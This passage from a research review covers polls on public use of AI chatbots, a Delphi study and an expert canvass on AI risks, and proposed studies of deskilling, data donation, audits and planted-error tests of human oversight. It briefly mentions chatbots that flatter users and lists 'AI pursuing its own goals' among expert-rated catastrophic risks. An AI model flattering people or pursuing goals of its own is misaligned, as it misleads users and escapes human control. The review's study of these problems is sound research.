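| Pew, 5,273 adults | 12–18 October | Are using chatbots for information about the elections | 8% |
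| National Conference on Citizenship | Before the elections | Have used chatbots to learn about candidates | 25% |
| Same survey | Before the elections | Have used AI for at least one election task | 40% |

The Change Research figure comes from caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the Pew figure from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), and the last two from Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*.

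Wording probably explains part of the difference. People can easily state a plan and then forget it, and a list of specific tasks may remind them of uses that a general question would not. Timing could also matter. Lebanon24 reports that the 25% figure was up from 14% two weeks earlier. Pew finished its survey 16 days before the vote, so it would have missed a late increase, but a jump that large could also come from differences between the two samples.

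Pew's figure is the best documented of these, but it may understate AI's influence on voters. Pew asked about chatbots, so someone who read an AI summary above a search result might reasonably have answered no. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, and another 10% were not sure.

Of the people who used chatbots for the elections, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, or roughly 8 million people. In the Change Research poll, 9% of undecided voters, whom a chatbot might influence most, said they were likely to ask one, compared with 15% of people voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans.

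Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports that more than four in ten registered voters said they had believed something in a political advertisement and later found out it was AI-generated. The survey could not count voters who were fooled and never found out. The polling company surveyed people who had signed up to take surveys, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 points. Even a random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points for a result like this one.

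### Three rounds with 272 specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, run between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

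The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 35, 25 and 10 points would assign a 10% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.05. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody took new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones.

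| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts ranked two of the middle-range risks, centralised power and false information, among the five most severe risks overall, close behind dangerous capabilities. Loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort and loss of a shared reality ranked below the top five. Assuming precautions are taken, the experts gave each of these three a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, about the same as for AI pursuing its own goals.

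The order changed when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Loss of a shared reality then tied with dangerous capabilities, at 21.6% each. Over-reliance on AI, which came 20th for severity, rose to eighth. The order may have changed partly because only those with relevant expertise had rated the severity of each risk.

The scale probably contributed too. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, but had no category for lost skill, weaker judgement or loneliness. An expert who expected a whole generation to lose the ability to check AI's work would have had to rate that loss by the deaths, financial loss or damage to institutions it would cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters reaching the thresholds than to imagine gradual social changes doing so. The low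 rank of over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that it matters little.

The probabilities are also hard to take literally. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so "catastrophe" covers some fairly ordinary economic damage as well as a million deaths. The experts were not a random sample. Some nominated themselves, and of the 826 whom the researchers could track from invitation to response, only 20% completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

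### Elon University's survey

In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked a broader group about daily life. They invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics, analysts and others between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 answered at least one question. They call this a "non-scientific canvassing", and because fewer than 10% of those invited responded, the percentages describe only the people who replied.

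Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. 45% thought people would then be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, while about half thought they would be somewhat to very resilient. Respondents were evenly divided on whether people would be satisfied with AI. In their written answers they worried most about loss of human agency, which the Delphi experts had not put among their five most severe risks. But the respondents were writing about how people would cope with AI, while the experts were rating harms on a scale built largely around deaths, money and rights.

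One of the Elon questions was too broad to show what the experts expected. In response, 56% thought AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. A navigation app influences a driver, who can still ignore it, whereas an automated system that rejects a loan application controls the result. An expert who expected only influence and one who expected only control could have given the same answer.

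The essays are more useful than the percentages because they explain how the writers think people might lose control. Many of the experts expect people to accept AI's influence passively, feeling no need to resist it. Others are optimistic, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who expects people to cope with this change as they have with earlier ones. Of the 197 writers who answered a question about it, 26% said they had used a language model to help write their essay.

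### Forecasts that somebody can check

Neither group of experts has a record of accurately predicting AI's social effects. Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for proven forecasting skill, and they note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Letting experts see one another's answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't show whether the answer they move towards is right.

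The Delphi experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. If these risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be at most 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%. Reaching late 2030 without any of them would then suggest that the experts had been too pessimistic. But the risks are probably linked, since a war could set off several at once, so avoiding them all would be weaker evidence. Governments may also take new precautions in the meantime, which would weaken the evidence further.

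Forecasting contests use more precise questions. Saeri and colleagues mention one on Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They also cite tournaments that gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though one of these defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Because these questions are about disasters, the answers do not show whether anyone can predict what will happen to people's skills, friendships or knowledge. Nobody could mark a prediction that people will be "a little" resilient right or wrong.

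### When the question or the technology changes

Opinion polls on the pace of AI look steady. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who thought the pace was about right was 19% in the first poll and 27% in the second, but this difference may reflect the answers offered rather than a change in opinion. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%.

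Other polls suggest that opinion of AI has worsened. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports a similar trend for AI in general. Meanwhile, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Early users chose AI because they liked it, while some later ones may have started because an employer or a search engine gave them little choice. Average opinion among users could therefore fall even if nobody changed their mind.

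Repeating the same questions helps to distinguish changes in opinion from the effects of different wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. But the chatbots people had in mind in July may have differed from those they had used in February.

### Questions that only a survey can answer

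One in five chatbot users told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, yet relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's logs. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages. If a fifth of users devoted one message in ten to such subjects, those messages would make up 2% of the total.

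Surveys also reach people who don't appear in any log. Among adults in Pew's February survey who did not use chatbots, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited worries about their personal information and 45% did not trust chatbots to be accurate. People can also report what they have stopped doing, like the mathematicians who said they no longer shared unfinished work.

Only the public can say what it wants AI to decide. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that nearly three quarters of American adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. In an AP-NORC survey, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.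 AP-NORC did not mention any downside in the question, though, and most people also thought it highly important to protect workers, limit environmental harm and grow the economy.

The Delphi experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, but in Pew's February survey 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly. The demand for human supervision is mostly a demand for formal control. A bank could meet it by having an employee sign every decision the AI makes, even if that employee could not tell a good decision from a bad one.

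## Studies that would fill the gaps

Researchers could test directly whether a bank employee who signs off on an AI's decisions can tell good ones from bad. They could also test whether years of AI use change what people can do alone. Some open questions call for years of testing, and others for a lottery, an audit or a week without AI.

### Testing the same people for five years

The 2025 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, shows why testing people once is not enough. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* reports that, among students from similar homes, those who never used a chatbot to draft assignments averaged 509 in science, while those who did so almost every day averaged 481. The gap is equivalent to well over a year of schooling. But struggling students may be more likely to have a chatbot write for them, and students who used AI once or twice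 a year scored lower than weekly users. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether the chatbot use or the low scores came first.

A panel of 10,000 people, tested every six months for five years, could do this. If 10% left each year, about 5,900 would remain at the end. The United States already has a good base for such a panel. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of 12,224 people about AI twice in a year for *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (2026). A skills panel would add supervised tests and would also have to recruit teenagers.

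In each round, people would write a short argument, do some everyday calculations, look up a disputed fact and check an AI's answer for mistakes. They would do half the tasks alone and half with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who used it did worse alone afterwards than their scores with AI had suggested.

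The panel also needs to record how people use AI, because an hour spent checking a draft with AI is different from an hour spent asking AI to write one. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends tracking whether people still define the problem, make the first attempt and check the result themselves.

Suppose people's scores fall by 0.1 SD a year relative to their own earlier trend after they start having AI write their first drafts, while the scores of people who only have AI correct their drafts do not fall. Schools and employers would then have a reason to make people write their own first drafts, but not to restrict AI in general. If neither group declined over several years, schools and employers could drop rules whose only purpose is to preserve skill. A panel study cannot fully establish cause, because someone might start delegating due to an illness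 or a new job that also affects their scores.

### Getting usage records without a company's permission

People underreport their chatbot use in surveys, so the panel should link test scores to actual usage records. Users can obtain these themselves, because European data protection law gives people a right to the data companies hold about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to collect about 825,000 exchanges from 300 people, paying each person $5 for their conversations. The records covered almost two years per person on average. OpenAI could not choose what the researchers studied or published.

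Donors are unusual, however, and many do not donate twice. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes 2,884 regular ChatGPT users from a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 767 finished an initial study and donated their history, and researchers received 425 histories when they contacted the donors again. At that rate, fewer than 1,500 people in a panel of 10,000 would donate twice.

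Willingness to donate can also be related to what researchers want to measure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate their chats if they were single or confided more in the chatbot, and less likely if they used it intensively or had higher well-being. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which adjusts the results using an estimate of how likely each person was to donate. The correction depends on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data, so everyone in a panel should take the skill tests whether or not they donate anything.

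Removing names does not make the records anonymous. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described themselves. A language model then inferred users' country with a score of 0.86 and their gender with a score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. It also misclassified half of the women as men, so such inferences can misrepresent people as well as expose them.

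A panel could reduce the risk by collecting less data from most participants. Participants in *GPTFootprint* (2025) ran a small program that counted their ChatGPT queries, and they reported only the totals. A similar program could separately count requests for finished text, explanations and checks. A smaller group could donate full chat histories to a secure server, where software would classify them and researchers would delete them on a fixed date. Conversations often mention relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part, which is a good reason not to publish the text.

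Records of what a company changed in its models, and when, are harder to get. Researchers who need them should sign an agreement with the company before the study starts, allowing it to check a paper for confidential details but not to delay or veto it. A university should also hold the list of who got which version, so nobody can change the groups after seeing the results.

### Drawing lots for access

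Researchers could measure how a year of access to an AI system affects pupils' unaided skill by using a lottery to decide which whole schools or classes get it first. They would test all pupils without the system at the start and end of the year, including those who rarely use it but whose teachers and classmates do. The remaining schools or classes would then get access. Researchers would need test results, attendance and total usage, but not the conversations with the system.

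Estonia came close to doing this. Its AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that asks questions instead of giving answers. According to the plan on estonia.ee, grades 10 and 11 would start in September 2025, with vocational schools and new 10th-graders following a year later. But students in different grades and types of school differ in many other ways. If officials had chosen by lottery which schools started first, the same gradual rollout would have produced a much fairer comparison.

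When people can already get AI, researchers can use an encouragement design. They would randomly choose half of a group of adults to receive a free subscription and weekly reminders, and leave the others to do as they like. The main comparison, called intention-to-treat, is between everyone who got the encouragement and everyone who did not, whether or not they used AI. It measures the effect of the offer, which is what a government or employer controls.

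Researchers can then estimate the effect of AI use on people who used it only because they were encouraged. If encouragement raises the share of people using AI by 40 percentage points and raises average scores by 0.04 SD, the effect on those extra users is 0.04 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1 SD. This works only if encouragement affects scores through AI use alone, so a reminder that also taught people how to study would bias the estimate.

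The result would matter most to whoever pays for the subscriptions. An employer might buy them if employees did better work with AI and their unaided skill held steady, but add regular practice without AI if that skill fell. To study effects on a whole community, researchers could encourage AI use in randomly chosen towns and track what residents publish, which sources they read and how often they consult one another. With 40 towns, they would detect only large effects, but they could measure changes that would not occur in a trial of isolated individuals.

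### How many people a trial needs

A difference of 0.1 SD would move an average student up past only 4 in every 100 students. But a loss of that size would soon be serious if it recurred every year, so a long study should be able to detect it.

Random differences between groups can look like effects or hide real ones. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, which is called the 5% significance level. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, called 80% power. On a standard bell curve, these two choices correspond to the distances 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people in each of two equal groups is then

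2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people.

Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their scores tend to be similar, and 25 classmates provide less information than 25 pupils from different schools. The intra-class correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in scores lies between classes. With classes of 25, a study would then need 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many pupils as one that sampled pupils independently.

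| Trial | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals assigned separately | 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² | 1,570 |
| Whole classes of 25 | 1,570 × 2.2 | 3,450 |
| Whole classes, 30% of pupils drop out | 3,450 ÷ 0.7 | 4,930 |
| Encouragement that raises use by 40 points, individuals assigned separately, nobody drops out | 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² | 9,800 |

The school trial would therefore need nearly 400 classes across its two groups, with 4,930 pupils in each group. This is slightly cautious because it assumes that whole classes drop out. If dropouts were spread evenly across classes, about 4,100 pupils per group would be enough, since classmates tend to have similar results and researchers learn more from the same number of pupils when classes are smaller. Recruiting more pupils would not correct the bias if struggling pupils left one group more often than the other, so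 researchers should also pay to track down and test as many leavers as they can.

The encouragement trial needs to be larger because most people behave the same way with or without the encouragement. If it changes the behaviour of 40% of people, and the effect on them is 0.1 SD, the average effect across the group is only 0.04 SD. With 30% dropout, the trial would need about 14,000 people per group. A good test at the start can reduce all these numbers. If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first scores removes about half of the random variation, and the 1,570 falls to about 800.

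Estonia's experience shows how low take-up makes an app's benefits harder to detect. In November 2026, ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reported that about 3,200 students used the school app each week, or one in six of those with a licence. If the app raised weekly users' scores by 0.1 SD, the average gain among all students who had it would be under 0.02 SD. To detect that gain, a trial comparing students with and without the app would need about 56,500 students per group, more than the 42,000 the whole programme may eventually serve. If the gain for weekly users were 0.3 SD, the trial would need about 6,300 per group, so a trial within the programme could still detect a large benefit.

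### Repeating the same audit every month

An audit would measure whether AI gives the public accurate information from a variety of sources, and whether this is improving. Each month, auditors would put the same questions to the most popular assistants and search engines, through the products people use. The questions would cover health, money, law, local services and elections, in several languages. Experts would write the correct answers in advance. The auditors would keep some questions secret and replace a few each month, so companies could not prepare for all of them.

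Auditors who asked 1,350 questions a round could usually detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%. They should repeat some questions, since the same assistant can answer differently an hour later. They should also vary what the supposed user has revealed about themselves.

Variety needs a separate measure, such as the effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of each source's squared share of citations. If five sources each supply 20% of citations, the effective number is 5. If one supplies 60% and the other four supply 10% each, it is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5, even though readers still see five names. Auditors have to calculate this across many users as well as within each answer, because every answer could cite five good sources while the whole country read the same five.

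The audit needs no private data, but it would be more useful if panel members donated some of the real questions they had asked. Regulators should decide in advance what results would make them act. For instance, they might require assistants to link to official pages on voting if serious errors stayed above 2% for three months. A fall in the number of sources would be less conclusive, since an assistant might be dropping bad ones. If the number fell and accuracy did not improve, publishers and competition authorities would have a much stronger case for intervening.

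### Trials of possible remedies

Developers have built tutors that withhold answers, and the trial in Turkish schools suggests that these can prevent a loss of learning. But pupils in an experiment may be unable to switch to another app, as they could elsewhere. ERR News reports that Estonian students said they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answered faster. If a guided tutor raised its users' scores by 0.2 SD but only one in six students used it, the average gain across all students would be about 0.03 SD.

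*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports early results from a trial of study mode, OpenAI's guided tutor, with more than 300 university students. Students with access to it scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary online resources, but not detectably higher in neuroscience. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial cannot show whether study mode is better than plain ChatGPT. Schools deciding what to buy need a trial that gives one group a guided tutor, another a plain chatbot and a third neither, then tests all pupils without AI help a term later, including those who ignored the tutor.

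Another possible remedy is to make users more aware of what they are handing over to AI. In August 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to one of five conditions for practising fractions, then tested them without AI. According to the full title of *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on people's own thinking "reduces cognitive offloading", meaning they left less of the work to the assistant. A longer study should test whether this effect lasts for months, since people may start to click past the feedback.

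Researchers could test less sycophantic models and visible sources in one trial. Half of the participants would get a chatbot trained to flatter less, and half of each group would see the relevant passage from a source beside each factual claim. If neither change alters the other's effect, about 3,140 people finishing the trial would be enough to test each change for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, because each person counts in both comparisons.

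Participants would use their chatbot for three months. To test the effect of less flattery, researchers would ask people who had described a quarrel whether they had made up and, with permission, ask the other person too. To test the effect of visible sources, they would show participants some false answers and record who noticed. They would also count how many people switched to a rival chatbot. If frank advice led to more reconciliations and users stayed, a company could make it the default. If users left, no company would want to adopt it first, and a rule for all companies would make more sense. If people with visible sources caught no more mistakes than others, regulators should stop treating links as a safeguard.

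### A week without the AI

Tests of effective control that would work in a parliament, such as planting errors and working without AI for a time, would also work in a government department. A study could cover 40 public offices where AI drafts decisions on benefit claims and staff approve them. In 20 offices chosen by lottery, staff would handle claims without AI one day a month, while the other 20 would carry on as usual. Supervisors in all 40 would secretly plant errors in some of the AI's drafts, just as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

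To distinguish an 80% detection rate from a 60% rate, the study would need roughly 80 planted errors in each group, or several times as many if only a few people do the checking. At the end of the year, all the offices would work for a week without AI. Independent experts would then compare the accuracy and speed of that week's decisions with those from a normal week. The study would need case files and the experts' judgements, but no data from an AI company.

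If the offices with monthly practice caught clearly more errors, the government could require monthly practice everywhere. If neither group could produce sound decisions during the week, even slowly, the government should not count staff approval as human oversight, and should keep a second supplier or train a reserve team. If staff did well without practice days, the government could save the money it would have spent on them.

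These tests could harm people if researchers are careless. Supervisors have to remove every planted error before it reaches a claimant, and urgent claims should be exempt from the week without AI. Hospitals should use recorded scans or simulated patients, since switching off a helpful system could lead to a missed diagnosis. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. Managers should not use the scores to punish individuals, or staff will learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

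### Rehearsing real decisions

None of these studies can be done on an AI system that nobody has built. For such cases, Parson and colleagues proposed studying the decisions to develop, train, test and deploy AI, and the people and organisations that make them. Researchers would ask what each one wants, what it can do and how it expects others to respond. Companies want profit, but they also need to attract scarce researchers, who may care about scientific interest or prestige. Governments may want political control or an advantage over rivals.

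Estonia again offers a real case. Its agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027, and the foundation behind AI Leap is looking for a provider to run the school app from March 2027 until the end of August 2028. An assessment of AI Leap by the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu includes among the risks price rises, service failures and a foreign provider whose system conveys values at odds with Estonia's. A scenario exercise could present such risks as separate futures in which the price doubles, the app fails during exams, or a free rival does a week's homework in a minute.

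Several groups would work through the same futures separately, with people playing the foundation, the ministry, the provider, teachers and students. Each group would record what it would do, what evidence would make it change course and which contract would be acceptable in all three futures. According to the University of Cambridge essay, existing methods tend to favour either deep expertise or wide participation. To combine the two, engineers could check which events are technically plausible, while teachers, students and officials decide how they would respond.

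The organisers would measure whether separate groups found the same weakness and compare the groups' written expectations with events two years later. If every group got into trouble because the schools could not move their records to another provider, the foundation should insist on a right to export them. An exercise can reveal a weak plan, but not how likely any of the futures is. Parson and colleagues thought such methods help to discipline speculation but do not overcome deep uncertainty.

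### When the AI changes and everyone already uses it

Many models will be replaced during a five-year panel study, which can make it hard to separate changes in users from changes in the models. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and that steering became more prominent after the release of GPT-4o. Users may have become more compliant, or the newer model may have made more suggestions.

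Researchers can separate the effects of new models from the effects of people's growing experience. They can keep a copy of an openly available model and use it in every round of testing, so that any change in people's scores with that model comes from the people. They can also add new participants every six months. If veterans and newcomers change their behaviour in the same month, a new model is the likely reason. If people change after about a year of use, whenever they started, experience is more likely the reason.

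Groups that have never used AI are disappearing. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only 13.7% of 15-year-olds said they never used it for schoolwork, though the share was 39.1% in Japan. Sutrop's *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* reports that 90% of upper secondary students in Estonia had used AI in their studies by early 2024. The remaining non-users are not a fair comparison group, because some of them choose not to use AI. The head of AI Leap described such students in ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*.

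Partial substitutes include comparing kinds of AI use instead of use with non-use, giving students questions from tests that earlier students took before 2022, and comparing tasks. FutureEd describes a study by Rismanchian that compared mathematical word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to hand over. If students get worse only at the word problems, a general decline in schooling is a less likely cause.

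Older adults are the largest group in the United States who could still join a trial that assigns access to AI by lottery. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 19% of those aged 65 and over said in February 2026 that they had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 61% of adults under 30. A trial could show whether AI helps older people stay independent or weakens their existing skills, but it would reveal little about children who are still learning to write.

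Researchers cannot ethically assign children to spend years with or without AI, but they can delay access by a term or a year, compare two designs that both seem reasonable, and stop early if one group falls clearly behind. In studies of AI companionship or flattery, they should also exclude people in crisis, watch for signs of distress and have a clinician ready to step in.

### What is under way in 2026

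In the largest current project, the University of Tartu in Estonia is working with Stanford University and OpenAI on a randomised trial that combines students' chat logs with standardised tests. OpenAI said in March that the study would involve nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. Findings were expected by the end of 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The trial took longer to prepare because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December 2025. As a result, students got the app months after their teachers got other AI tools.

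OpenAI is a supplier and research partner in the trial, and it helped develop the measures, which include software that grades how students interact with its product. The independent tests are therefore the most valuable part of the trial. The change of provider complicates any longer follow-up, but it could become an experiment if schools switched on randomly chosen dates.

Other funders have begun to pay for slower research. England's Education Endowment Foundation committed up to £2.5 million to research on how generative AI affects young people's learning, according to its *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. It invited research teams to express interest in June 2026. In Denmark, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Generative AI in Education* describes a project that will combine laboratory experiments with long-term classroom studies. The historian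 Matthew Connelly has led trials in undergraduate writing classes since spring 2025, according to Columbia University's *A research program on the ethics and effectiveness of using generative AI*.

The most ambitious plan is the AI Century Study, in which AIR, an American research organisation, intends to follow people's lives for 100 years. OpenAI has set up a Learning Lab, a research network meant to continue across future model releases, according to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

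Nearly all of this work concerns students. None of these programmes plans to test office or hospital staff by switching off their AI or planting errors for them to find, although such a test would cost far less than following thousands of children. New funding would probably achieve the most if it went to these tests and to recruiting adults for a skills panel before even more of them use AI every day.

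### Whether slow studies can keep up

AI is improving quickly, and by the end of a five-year study it may do the tasks so well that nobody needs the skills the study measured. Quick trials and monthly audits are better than long studies for questions about a particular model, such as how often it gets election dates wrong.

Long studies can report results before they end, however. A panel with two rounds of tests a year would produce its first comparison within months, and researchers could add a short randomised trial whenever an important model came out. Estonia's next contract will last about 18 months, so results at the end of each school year would arrive in time to influence the following contract. Institutions also change more slowly than models, and a law or curriculum adopted in 2027 may still be in force in 2035.

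Some results also become more important as AI improves. Liu and colleagues asked what prolonged AI use does to people's abilities, and a more capable assistant gives people less reason to practise. If AI eventually did a task almost perfectly, losing the human skill might be harmless, as it is for most people who can no longer do long division. The tests with planted errors would help to show where that is true, because they measure whether people notice the AI's mistakes.

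Researchers can still analyse today's chat logs in 2032, but by then it will be too late to test how well today's 14-year-olds wrote before another five years of using AI. If money is short, researchers should therefore run the first round of unaided tests now, store the results and decide later how long to continue.
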